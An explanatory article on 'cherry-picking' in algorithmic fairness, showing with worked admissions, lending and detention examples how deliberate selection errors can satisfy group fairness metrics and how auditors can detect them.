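# Fairness washing by deliberate error: meeting a fairness metric by selecting people expected to fail, and how audits can detect it

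## What the practice is and the terms needed to discuss it

Universities, lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to admit, lend to, hire or detain. Researchers and regulators often check these decisions for discrimination by comparing one statistic across demographic groups, such as the share of applicants who get a loan or the share of borrowers who repay one. Such a statistic is called a *group fairness metric*, and the decisions count as fair by that metric when its value is the same in each group. A decision-maker can close a gap between groups by making a few deliberate mistakes in one of them, choosing people it expects to fail until the values match. Researchers call the resulting pattern *cherry-picking*.

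Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, give the standard example, which their colleague Daphne Lenders supplied. A developer has built a model that predicts whether an applicant would do well at university or drop out. When the university admits students on the model's advice, a smaller share of the admitted men than of the admitted women turn out to be good students. This may mean that the university holds women to a higher standard, admitting only those most likely to succeed while taking more of a chance on men. But two groups held to the same standard can also have different success rates if one contains a larger share of strong applicants. The law in the example requires similar success rates among admitted men and women, so the university has to change whom it admits.

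The university refuses to raise the men's success rate, because that would mean turning away many men who might have done well, and the developer agrees. The remaining option is to lower the women's rate. The developer suggests lowering the bar for women to admit those who had just missed out. Many of these women would graduate, so the rate would fall slowly and the university would have to admit a fair number before the two rates met. The staff are overworked and see every extra student as extra work, so they would rather admit a few women who will clearly drop out. Each of them adds a failure and no graduate, so a handful is enough, and they will soon leave. The university's defence is that it gave these women an opportunity and is not to blame if they fail.

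Favier and Calders concede that the example is unrealistic, but it shows that two very different admissions policies can produce the same figure, and that a regulator who looks only at that figure cannot tell the policies apart.

### The four outcomes, and what counts as success

Every decision about a person falls into one of the four cells of the *confusion matrix*. Selection here means the favourable decision, such as to grant admission, a loan or a job.

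| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | True positive (TP): gets in and graduates | False positive (FP): gets in and drops out |
| **Not selected** | False negative (FN): turned away, would have graduated | True negative (TN): turned away, would have dropped out |

A university learns in time which of its students graduate, but it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have fared, so it has to estimate the counts in the bottom row. It therefore also has to estimate a group's *base rate*, the share who would succeed if the university took everyone, which is (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

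The columns also depend on what "success" means. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) give the example of college admissions in their survey, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. There is a true outcome to check against if success means graduating with good grades, but not if the data record only whether a past committee admitted the applicant. The "actual" outcome is then the committee's judgement, with whatever prejudice went into it.

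When the university decides, nobody knows whether an applicant would succeed. At most, the university has a *success probability*, the chance that this person would succeed if selected, given what it knows about them. The usual way to turn these probabilities into decisions is to set a *threshold* and select everyone above it and nobody below it. Lowering the threshold brings in more future graduates and more future dropouts. It also tends to lower the success rate among those selected, because the people added have lower success probabilities than those already selected. A *group-specific threshold* is one that may differ between groups, like the one the developer proposes in the story.

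### The metrics

Most group fairness metrics are ratios of the four cells, which the auditor computes for each group and compares. These metrics have many names, and the table gives the most common ones, following Makhlouf and her co-authors.

| Metric | Ratio that must be equal across groups | What equality means for the university | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | It admits the same share of women as of men. | Demographic parity, statistical parity |
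| True positive rate parity | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the applicants who would graduate, it admits the same share in each group. | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate parity | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the applicants who would drop out, it admits the same share in each group. | Predictive equality |
| Equalised odds | Both of the two rates above | The shares match among future graduates and also among future dropouts. | Separation, error rate balance |
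| Precision parity | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the applicants it admits, the same share graduate in each group. | Predictive parity, PPV parity |

The law in the university story requires the last of these. Precision is the success rate among those selected, so calculating it takes outcomes only for the people the university admitted. Selection-rate parity needs no outcomes, while the true and false positive rates need outcomes for both admitted applicants and rejected ones, who make up the bottom row of the matrix.

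Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity partly because they were dissatisfied with selection-rate parity. If women would graduate at a higher rate than men, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would admit women at a higher rate and so fail selection-rate parity. The same model would satisfy equalised odds, because it would admit every future graduate and no future dropout in either group.

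One set of decisions can pass some of these tests and fail others. In an invented hiring example from the Makhlouf survey, five women and seven men apply for a job, and the model selects everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. Three of the women and five of the men are labeled suitable in the data.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| True positive rate | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
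| False positive rate | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Precision | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Only the false positive rates are equal, and because each group has just two unsuitable applicants, that equality depends on one person in each group. The rule still selects the highest scorers among the women and among the men, so by its own scores it doesn't cherry-pick anyone. Unequal metrics therefore don't show that a rule cherry-picks, and the university's case shows that equal metrics don't rule it out.

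### The definition of cherry-picking

Favier and Calders define cherry-picking by comparing people within one group. Write y = 1 for success and ŷ = 1 for selection, and take any two people x and x′ from the same group. A decision rule does not cherry-pick if, for every such pair:

if P(y = 1 | x) < P(y = 1 | x′), then P(ŷ(x′) = 0 | ŷ(x) = 1) = 0

The first half picks out pairs in which x′ is more likely to succeed than x. The second half requires that, if the rule selects x, it has zero chance of rejecting x′. A rule that breaks this condition for any pair cherry-picks. We can call the condition *within-group order*, because it means that nobody is selected ahead of a person in the same group with a higher success probability. The university's plan clearly breaks it by admitting a woman who is almost sure to drop out and rejecting a woman who only just missed the bar.

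A rule that keeps within-group order amounts to a threshold in each group. Two applicants in the same group with identical prospects can receive different answers only if they are at the threshold. Favier and Calders consider a stricter version that would forbid this too, but they set it aside because, when many people share the same probability, a decision-maker may have to split them to reach a given rate.

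The definition compares candidates only with others in the same group. A university may admit a woman with a 60 per cent probability of success and reject a man with 65 per cent without cherry-picking, provided it also admits every woman above 60 per cent. Favier and Calders allow this because past bias may have skewed the two groups' distributions, in which case a different threshold compensates for it, and because an affirmative action policy may call for different criteria.

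That makes it a narrow test. A university that admitted no women would pass, and so would one that held women to a much higher standard than men. An auditor who finds within-group order intact has ruled out one abuse and should check for others.

The formal condition does not depend on motive, even though the paper's abstract describes a cherry-picking model as one that "makes mistakes on purpose". A rule that selects applicants out of order by accident is cherry-picking just as the university's is, and most of the paper is about how ordinary optimisation can produce such rules without anyone intending harm. Nor does the condition depend on the size of the error. Passing over an applicant at 71 per cent for one at 70 counts as much as passing her over for someone certain to drop out, though only the second looks like something a regulator should pursue. The condition uses the true probabilities,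 given the facts on file. An auditor has only estimates, and poor estimates can make a rule that follows the order appear to break it, or the reverse.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates its name. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that selection-rate parity is too weak to define fairness. They described three situations in which parity holds but the result is still "blatantly unfair" from the individual's point of view.

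- **Reduced utility.** In one group's culture the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance; outside the group it is the other way round. An organisation that knows nothing of this looks for talent by selecting on economics. It takes equal shares from both populations, and from the first it takes the wrong people.
- **Self-fulfilling prophecy.** A decision-maker chooses unqualified members of a group so that their failure will "justify" discriminating against the group later.
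- **Subset targeting.** An advertiser shows a product to members of a group who are likely to want it, and to an equal share of outsiders who are very unlikely to. Exposure is equal, but a click on the advertisement now reveals a good deal about who belongs to the group.

The self-fulfilling prophecy is closest to the university's plan and is usually what writers on cherry-picking have in mind. Both involve selecting people expected to fail, but for different purposes. Dwork's decision-maker wants a bad track record to point to later, and selection-rate parity doesn't prevent this. The university only wants the metric to come out equal, and it does so because the women fail. The university could have met selection-rate parity by adding any women, including strong candidates, but to meet precision parity it needs the women it adds to fail.

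Dwork and her co-authors also describe a milder variant, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates and the firm takes little care to invite the best ones. Here the firm is trying to satisfy a check. They say that this "apparently occurs", but their source is a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, so the report is plausible but unconfirmed. The paper's appendix, a catalogue of discriminatory practices, adds a case that matches the university's motive better than the prophecy does. In "reverse tokenism", a bank rejects one obviously qualified applicant from outside the protected group so that it can cite this person whenever a member of the group complains of discrimination. Like the university, the bank makes a deliberate error to create evidence of fairness. Unlike the university, it makes the error against someone outside the protected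 group, and its evidence is a single case rather than a statistic.

The same appendix notes that a less malicious vendor might choose members of the group at random and create the bad track record unintentionally. Later writers discussed both the careless and the malicious versions. Hardt and colleagues observed that selection-rate parity lets a decision-maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, and that this can happen naturally when there is little training data on the second group. The Makhlouf survey classifies careful selection in one group and random selection in the other as "masking", a term from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst for intentional discrimination that is made to look neutral. According to the survey, masking can defeat several fairness metrics but is easiest with selection-rate parity.

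Fleisher (2021), in the philosophical paper *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, applies the term "cherry-picking" to examples from *Fairness Through Awareness*, which does not use the term itself. He means cases in which a decision-maker chooses members of a sensitive group at random, or maliciously to undermine the group. In his illustration, a college vets its majority applicants carefully but fills a proportionate number of minority places by lot, which is hard on the diligent minority applicants who miss out. He gives the example while making the case for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, though he later argues that this principle is not a complete account of fairness.

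Favier and Calders made the term "cherry-picking" more precise and shifted its meaning somewhat. They use it to describe the order of the people chosen, however that order came about, whereas Fleisher used it to describe how the choice was made, by lot or by malice. They also write that others have described cherry-picking as "blatantly unfair", citing Dwork and Fleisher. In Dwork's 2011 paper, that phrase covers all three parity examples, including the organisation that picked the wrong people out of ignorance, so it is weak support for calling deliberate error in particular blatantly unfair.

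The term also has an unrelated use. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies it to selecting explanations, rather than people as in the university's case. These explanations state what would have had to be different for a person to get another decision.

### How it differs from other fairwashing

*Fairwashing* is the wider practice of making an unfair decision system appear fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined it as leading people to believe, wrongly, that a model follows certain ethical values. In the form they studied, a company whose model is too complex or too secret for an auditor to read offers a simple set of rules to explain it. The rules agree with the real model on most cases, but they treat the groups more equally than the model does. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing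 the risk of fairwashing*, found that such rules can also rationalise the model's later decisions about people the rules were not designed for.

Other forms manipulate the evidence given to the auditor rather than the explanation. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a dishonest company could alter the dataset it gives an auditor so that the data appear to comply with a fairness metric. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that submits one model for certification and deploys another, which produces the same outputs on the cases the auditor checked but may produce any output on other cases. In all of these schemes, the auditor gets an inaccurate description of the decisions people receive.

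The university's description is accurate, because it does admit those women, they do drop out, and the two success rates are equal. An auditor with all the records would compute the same figure. The falsehood is in offering the equal rates as proof that the university treats women and men alike. *Fair Enough?* (2023) observes that the idea of fairwashing, first applied to explanations, extends naturally to techniques for making models fair. On that reading, the university is also fairwashing, but by changing its decisions rather than its explanation of them. A developer whose software cherry-picks without anyone's knowledge is in a different position, at least until someone who knows about it presents the figure as proof of fairness.

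The difference matters for auditing. An auditor can expose a substitution by comparing the deployed model with the certified one, or the submitted data with the original records. Neither check would catch the university, because it forged nothing in its file. The auditor has to look among the women who applied and identify those the university rejected in order to admit women it expected to fail.

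## How each fairness metric responds to deliberate errors

In this constructed example, 2,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the university. It admits 1,000 of the men but only the 100 women most likely to succeed. We treat the outcomes of rejected applicants as known.

| Applicants | Would graduate | Would drop out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Men rejected | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
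| Women ranked 1 to 100, admitted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Women ranked 101 to 300, rejected | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Women ranked 301 to 1,000, rejected | 120 | 580 | 700 |

Precision is 60 per cent for men and 80 per cent for women, and the law in the story requires the two figures to match.

The pool of women is fixed at 300 future graduates and 700 future dropouts, so every metric for them depends only on how many of each the university admits. It initially admits 80 future graduates and 20 future dropouts. If the men's admissions don't change, parity on each metric puts a simple condition on these two numbers.

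| Metric | Men's value | What parity requires of the women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | Two dropouts for every three graduates |
| False positive rate | 32% | 224 dropouts |
| Selection rate | 50% | Graduates and dropouts together make 500 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 240 graduates |

Admitting one more dropout changes only the second count. Admitting more dropouts can therefore meet the first three conditions, but never the fourth. The number of extra dropouts needed differs greatly among the first three.

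### Two routes to equal precision

The university can honestly bring the graduation rate among admitted women to 60 per cent by lowering their threshold. It admits the next 200 women in rank order, half of whom graduate, for a total of 180 graduates among 300 women. It can also wash the metric by instead adding 33 women who are almost certain to drop out. That gives 80 graduates among 133 women, which rounds to 60 per cent.

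The washed route needs far fewer extra admissions because women who are certain to drop out lower the graduation rate faster than women with an even chance of graduating. At 60 per cent precision, 60 of 100 admitted women would graduate. The university expects 80, a surplus of 20. Each extra woman admitted raises the number of graduates needed by 0.6 and the number expected by her probability of graduating. A woman with an even chance therefore reduces the surplus by 0.1, so eliminating it takes 200 such women. A woman certain to drop out reduces it by 0.6, so eliminating it takes about 33.

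More generally, lowering precision to a target *k* takes TP/*k* − (TP + FP) certain failures, here 80/0.6 − 100, regardless of the size of the applicant pool. If the university had admitted ten women, eight of whom graduated, it would have needed only three or four dropouts, so the manoeuvre takes the fewest extra admissions where a group has few members already selected. It also takes little skill, because a university that couldn't identify near-certain dropouts could admit women at random from the bottom 700. About one in six of them would graduate, so it would need 47 women instead of 33.

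| | Selection rate | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 60% | 80% | 32% |
| Women, before | 10% | 80% | 26.7% | 2.9% |
| Women, honest route | 30% | 60% | 60% | 17.1% |
| Women, washed route | 13.3% | 60.2% | 26.7% | 7.6% |

Under the washed route, the university still rejects 220 women who would have graduated, while the honest route cuts that number to 120. Precision doesn't reflect this difference because its formula excludes rejected applicants. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that precision parity is not sufficient wherever fairness depends on false negatives, including in hiring and admission. But they recommend it for lending, because a bank has no outcomes for the applicants it rejects. An auditor may therefore have to rely on precision parity in the very settings where it is easiest to meet by deliberate error.

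Equal precision can also hide a double standard even when nobody has deliberately selected people expected to fail. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, gives a small example in which an algorithm scores one group correctly and underestimates the other. Both groups face the same nominal cut-off, but the underestimated candidates need better qualifications to clear it. Precision is 0.9 for both groups. In another example, the algorithm scores everyone perfectly and applies the same cut-off to all, yet precision is 0.78 in one group and 0.75 in the other because the qualified candidates in the first group are stronger.

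### False positive rates and selection rates

The university admits 32 per cent of the men who would drop out and 2.9 per cent of the women who would. It can reach false positive rate parity by admitting 204 more women who will drop out, for a total of 224. This is easy to detect because the women's precision falls from 80 per cent to 26 per cent. If the university had instead lowered the women's threshold until it admitted 224 who would drop out, their precision would have been at least 47 per cent and their true positive rate would have risen to at least 67 per cent.

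This metric ignores applicants who would graduate. The university could reject all 80 women who would graduate, admit 224 who would not, and still match the men's false positive rate. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore advise against relying on false positive rates alone for hiring and admissions, where the main worry is rejecting qualified people.

Selection-rate parity requires selecting 400 more women, but any 400 will do. The table compares three ways of choosing them. The first row gives limits instead of exact figures because the example does not specify the order within the bottom 700.

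| How the university picks the 400 | Graduates among the 500 | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next in rank order | At least 214 | At least 43% | At least 71% | At most 41% |
| By lot from the 900 it rejected | About 178 | 36% | 59% | 46% |
| Only future dropouts | 80 | 16% | 26.7% | 60% |

All three rows pass the metric. Because it can be met whichever women are selected, carelessness is a more likely problem here than deliberate error. In the middle row, carelessness leads to about 36 fewer graduates than the minimum that selecting in rank order would produce.

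Even the top row has a drawback, because the university has to go far down the ranking to find 400 women. Whether that helps them depends on what happens to people who are selected and then fail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a medical case where treatment benefits a patient, on average, only if the patient's chance of a good outcome is at least 50 per cent, and minority patients have systematically lower chances. Equalising treatment rates then means treating minority patients whom doctors expect it to harm, and perhaps withholding treatment from majority patients who would have benefited, so that both groups end up worse off. This happens even though patients are selected in the correct order within each group. Selection can similarly harm a borrower who defaults, and perhaps a student who leaves with debts and no degree.

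### True positive rates, and rejecting qualified men

Parity in true positive rates requires the university to admit 240 of the 300 women who would graduate. It can't reach parity by admitting women who would drop out, because that leaves the women's rate at 26.7 per cent. It has to find 160 more women who would graduate, and going down the ranking is the best way to find them.

The university could also close the gap by lowering the true positive rate for men. It admits 600 of the 750 men who would graduate. If it rejected 400 of those 600, it would admit 200 of the 750, and the true positive rate for men would also be 26.7 per cent. It could do this in two ways.

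- It could raise the threshold for men. To get down to 200 graduates it would have to reject at least 667 men, since the men it kept would be the strongest and would graduate at 60 per cent or better. This respects within-group order, so it is not cherry-picking under the definition that Favier and Calders give.
- It could pick out 400 men who were sure to graduate and reject only them, while keeping all 400 who would drop out. Men's precision would fall from 60 per cent to 33. This is cherry-picking, with the errors on the other side of the confusion matrix.

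Neither version helps any women. Researchers use the term *levelling down* for reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off, and the moral objections to it apply to both versions.

Levelling down also occurs in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements. Meta can meet the settlement's compliance metrics by showing the ads to fewer people. In tests with real ads, the system reduced the differences that the metrics measure, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. This is evidence of a gap in the metrics, but not evidence that Meta planned to exploit it.

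Another weakness of true positive rate parity is that it puts no limit on false positives. In an extreme hiring case from Makhlouf and colleagues, an employer hires one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so the true positive rates match at 50 per cent. It also hires 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women, which does not affect the metric. A university that had honestly reached 240 women graduates could likewise admit any number of women it expected to fail without changing the metric.

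### Equalised odds

In the example, equalised odds requires selecting 240 women who graduate and 224 who drop out. Deliberately selecting women expected to drop out can supply the 224 but not the 240. Equalised odds is therefore much harder to meet through deliberate error than any single metric that selecting dropouts can satisfy.

Equalized odds may also be hard to meet honestly. The top 300 women include 180 graduates and 120 dropouts, so the university needs another 60 graduates and can admit at most 104 more dropouts. At least 37 per cent of the women it adds must therefore graduate, but the average for the bottom 700 is 17 per cent. If the model ranks those 700 well, the best of them may reach the required rate. If it can't tell them apart, the university will find only about 22 more graduates by the time it has admitted 104 more dropouts, and its true positive rate for women will reach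 only 67 per cent, against 80 for men.

Hardt and colleagues describe the general problem using the *ROC curve*, which plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at each threshold. Thresholds alone can deliver equalised odds only where the two groups' curves cross. If they cross only at the useless extremes of admitting everyone and admitting no one, the decision-maker has to randomise, for instance by admitting everyone above an upper threshold, rejecting everyone below a lower one, and flipping a coin for those in between. In the example, the university could lower the men's true positive rate to 67 per cent by rejecting about 96 men who would graduate, while still admitting 400 who would not. Flipping a coin sometimes means rejecting a stronger man and admitting a weaker one, which breaks within-group order.

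Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the worst-predicted group limits what the decision-maker can achieve for anyone, which gives it a reason to collect better information about that group. That may be right over the long run, but an audit assesses current decisions. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that adjusting thresholds to meet equalised odds worked by levelling down, with every subgroup, including the worst-off, losing by a similar amount. An audit that reported only the gap between groups would have recorded an improvement in fairness for a model that had become worse for every subgroup.

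### Decisions that impose a burden

When selection is a burden, such as detention before trial, a true positive is a detained defendant who would have committed a crime if released, and a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have. False positive rate parity is then the natural metric to require. Makhlouf and colleagues favour it for criminal risk assessment, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the kind of equality that matters for due process in detention.

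A court can meet this metric by deliberate error, as the university could, but the people it wrongly selects go to jail. In another constructed case, two groups each include 1,000 defendants who would commit no crime if released. The court detains 300 of these harmless defendants in the first group and 100 in the second. If it detains 200 more from the second group, the detention rate for harmless defendants is 30 per cent in both groups, but nobody in the first group is better off.

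Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that a court can also equalise false positive rates by making its predictions worse. They used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending and supposed that a court detains everyone whose risk is above 25 per cent. At that threshold, the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants, even though the predictions were about equally good for both groups. The AUC, a standard measure of predictive quality, was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. It is the chance that a model rates a random reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

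They then degraded the scores for black defendants only, by grouping low-risk defendants with high-risk ones and giving everyone in a group its average risk. If they merge a defendant at 5 per cent with one at 35, both score 20 and the court releases both. If they merge one at 15 per cent with one at 45, both score 30 and the court detains both. As the groups grow, scores bunch around the overall average of 21 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the court detains fewer and fewer black defendants, whatever their actual risk. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

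The false positive rate does fall, and some harmless people go home who would otherwise have been in jail. But the court has also released high-risk defendants, and those it still detains are not the riskiest but, in Corbett-Davies and Goel's words, "simply unlucky". The result also counts against the hope that false positive rate parity will push decision-makers to gather better information, since a court could satisfy the metric by discarding information.

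For comparison, they worked out the least harmful way to equalise the rates with the good scores, which is to use a different threshold for each group, 17 per cent for one and 31 per cent for the other. The paper assigns the lower threshold to black defendants, but the figures appear to be swapped. A lower threshold for black defendants would widen the gap, and the paper's next sentences describe the threshold for white defendants as too strict. In their view, even this rule does harm, because it detains white defendants whom the court would otherwise release and releases black defendants with a risk above 25 per cent, whose most likely victims are in their own communities.

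An auditor could easily miss the degraded scores. They remain *calibrated*, meaning that of the people who score 20 per cent, about 20 per cent do reoffend. The court also detains everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. Within each group, it therefore appears to detain the people with the highest risk, and an auditor would have to check the information used to produce the scores to see that it doesn't. The same trick works for favourable decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their postcode, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated even though it refuses loans to creditworthy people in high-default areas, much as banks once did through the illegal practice of redlining.

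Degrading scores does not always lower the false positive rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) defines this rate without a threshold, as the average risk score given to people who would not reoffend. Under that definition, withholding information from calibrated scores can only make a group's errors worse. To equalise one kind of error, Pleiss and colleagues therefore had to degrade the scores of the group with *fewer* errors, by replacing some members' scores, chosen at random, with the group average. They prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, but they object to their own method because it makes predictions strictly worse for one group and selects the affected members at random. The method could not equalise the rates on data from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, because the white rate would have stayed below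 the black one even if every white defendant had been given the group average. An auditor needs to know which version of the false positive rate a claim refers to, because the same degradation can lower one and raise the other.

The false positive rate also depends on whom the police arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to enforce low-level drug laws mainly against black people, where most of those arrested pose little risk of violence and are released before trial. If 300 of 1,000 harmless defendants were in jail before the policy, and it brings in another 500 whom the court releases, the rate drops from 30 per cent to 20, even though the court still jails the same 300 harmless defendants.

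### Choosing a second metric

In each version of the manoeuvre, deliberate errors leave a trace in some metric other than the one they were meant to equalise.

| Metric made equal | Deliberate errors | Where they show |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Admit 33 women who will drop out | Women's true positive rate stays at 26.7%; the honest route lifts it to 60% |
| False positive rate | Admit 204 women who will drop out | Women's precision falls to 26%; rank order keeps it at 47% or more |
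| Selection rate | Admit 400 women who will drop out | Women's precision falls to 16%; rank order keeps it at 43% or more |
| True positive rate | Reject 400 men who would graduate | Men's precision falls from 60% to 33%, and their selection rate from 50% to 30% |

The true positive rate is therefore the best metric to check alongside equal precision. Where nobody can estimate how rejected applicants would have done, the selection rate is a rougher substitute that needs no outcome data. It rises from 10 to 30 per cent under the honest method, but only to 13.3 per cent under fairness washing.

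A gap in the second metric proves little by itself, since even the honest route leaves true positive rates of 60 and 80 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the reason, an identity due to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that holds for any set of decisions. Writing *p* for the base rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

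With precision at 60 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate must be 0.4 times the true positive rate for men, whose base rate is 37.5 per cent, and 0.29 times for women, whose base rate is 30 per cent. If either rate matches across groups, the other cannot, unless the university admits nobody. The same source gives an example in which the error rates nearly match but precision does not. Lowering one group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 brought its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent and its false negative rate to 26.6 per cent, close to the other group's 26.7 and 28.2 per cent. By the identity, its precision must have fallen to roughly 54 per cent, against 73 per cent in the other group. An auditor who saw only the precision figures might mistake the effect of an ordinary threshold for deliberate padding.

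The change in the second metric when the decision-maker fixed the first is more informative. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate as precision falls. If precision fell by 20 points and the true positive rate did not change, nearly all the people added failed.

If the law required any two of the four metrics to be equal instead of one, the numbers of graduates and dropouts among the selected women would both be fixed, leaving no freedom to pad. Equal precision and equal true positive rates would together require 240 graduates and 160 dropouts. No choice of women can be expected to achieve that with this model, because after the top 300 the university would need 60 graduates from the next 100, and even the women ranked just above those 100 graduate only half the time. Equal selection rates and equal true positive rates would be easier to achieve together, but the university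 would still need 60 graduates from the 200 women it selected after the top 300, when an average 200 from that band would include 34. It would have to follow its ranking closely and hope that the ranking is good.

The university could also reject admitted men by lot, which would leave their precision at 60 per cent and lower their true positive rate. If it kept the 33 extra women who drop out and rejected two-thirds of the admitted men at random, 333 men would remain, 200 of whom would graduate. Precision and true positive rates would then match in both groups. Deliberate error can therefore still satisfy this pair of metrics, but the university would have to reject 667 men as well as admit 33 extra women, and its whole aim was to avoid turning men away. Pairs that leave out the true positive rate are weaker safeguards in principle, because adding dropouts changes all three of the other metrics.

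Counts of errors are often easier to interpret than any of these rates. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of adjusting the output of a system that predicts which students will struggle. Along with the usual metrics, it tracked what the errors meant for students and advisers. In this setting, a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser ever contacts, and a false negative is a student who is doing fine and takes up a scarce appointment. The adjustments moved these errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged. The researchers attribute this to the limits that vendors' contracts place on colleges, not to deception, and their evidence comes from a single college under simulated contract terms. But an auditor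 of the university could count errors in the same way. On the washed route, the university admits 33 more women who drop out and no more who graduate. If it had instead admitted women in rank order until it had 33 more dropouts, it would also have admitted at least 33 more graduates. Because this comparison involves only women, the university can't hide the difference by changing how it admits men.

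## How optimisation can produce the same errors without intent

The university in the standard example knows that it is admitting women it expects to drop out. A decision-maker can produce a similar pattern without knowing it. A bank might set a fairness target, have software search for the most profitable decisions that meet it, and use the result. For some metrics, these decisions include rejecting strong applicants and selecting weak ones from the same group. An auditor who finds this pattern has found a fault in the decision rule, but not proof that anyone meant to cheat.

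### Why equal precision can favour the weakest candidates

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable decision rule under precision parity. Earlier research had shown that when groups must have equal selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, the best rule is an ordinary threshold in each group. Under precision parity, the best rule for one group is sometimes an upside-down threshold, which selects everyone below a cut-off and rejects the people most likely to succeed.

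The derivation begins with the decision-maker's profit. Suppose that selecting someone who succeeds is worth α, compared with rejecting them, and selecting someone who fails is worth β, which is lower and usually negative. If the decision-maker selects *n* people and a share *v* of them succeed, the total is

value = *n* × (α*v* + β(1 − *v*))

Here *v* is the precision. Once *v* is fixed, the bracket is constant, so the total depends only on how many people the decision-maker selects, not on which ones. If the bracket is positive, the decision-maker wants to select as many people as possible from each group while keeping the average success probability of those selected at *v*. If the bracket is negative, each selection loses money on average, so the decision-maker wants to select as few people as possible.

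The largest possible selection depends on how *v* compares with the group's base rate, which is the average success probability of the whole group.

- **The required precision is above the base rate.** Select the strongest person first and work down the ranking. The average starts high and falls towards the base rate, and the decision-maker stops when it reaches *v*. No larger selection can have this average, because the strongest people already have the highest average of any selection of their size. The result is an ordinary threshold.
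- **The required precision is below the base rate.** Select the weakest person first and work up. The average starts low and rises towards the base rate, and the decision-maker again stops at *v*. Any larger selection would have too high an average, even if it contained only the weakest people available. The result is an upper cut-off, and the people above it are rejected for being too good.

This is Theorem 3 of the paper. To illustrate the second case, suppose five people have success probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, so the base rate is 50 per cent. A bank that needs a precision of 40 per cent can lend to the four people with the lowest probabilities, whose average is exactly 40 per cent, but it has to turn away the person at 90 per cent. The formal proof assumes that the groups are large, that they include people at every level of probability, and that the probabilities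 are correct.

In the second case, the bank cannot reach that precision by selecting the strongest people first. Lowering the threshold reduces precision only to the group's base rate, which it reaches when the bank selects everyone. Any rule with lower precision must reject someone stronger than a person it selects. But precision parity requires only that the two groups have the same precision, so the bank can choose the shared value. This does not explain why a bank would choose a value below one group's base rate.

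Baumann and colleagues answer this with invented populations of borrowers. A repaid loan earns the bank 7 and a default costs it 3, so without a fairness requirement it would lend to anyone with at least a 30 per cent chance of repaying. One group has a base rate of 39 per cent and the other 60 per cent. At the 30 per cent threshold, their precisions are 51 and 63 per cent. The researchers then required equal precision, first with groups of equal size and then, in what they called population 3, with the higher-base-rate group a tenth the size of the other.

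| | Equal-sized groups | Higher-base-rate group a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank selects in the lower-base-rate group | Above 0.44 | Above 0.37 |
| Whom the bank selects in the higher-base-rate group | Above 0.08 | Below 0.84 |
| Common precision | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Only the relative size of the groups differs between the columns. To equalise precision, the bank can be stricter with the lower-base-rate group, lower precision in the other group, or do both. When the higher-base-rate group is small, lowering its precision costs the bank little, while being strict with the large group costs a lot, so the bank settles on a precision of 56 per cent. That is below the small group's base rate of 60 per cent, so the bank has to turn away that group's best borrowers.

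Calculations from the paper's distributions show that the upper cut-off at 84 per cent excludes about one in eight members of the small group, about 90 per cent of whom would have repaid. If the bank had kept the thresholds from the first column, it would have met precision parity, respected within-group order and earned only about 3 per cent less. Compared with those thresholds, the upper cut-off earns the bank about 0.13 more per member of the large group and 0.74 less per member of the small one. It raises total earnings only because the large group has ten times as many members.

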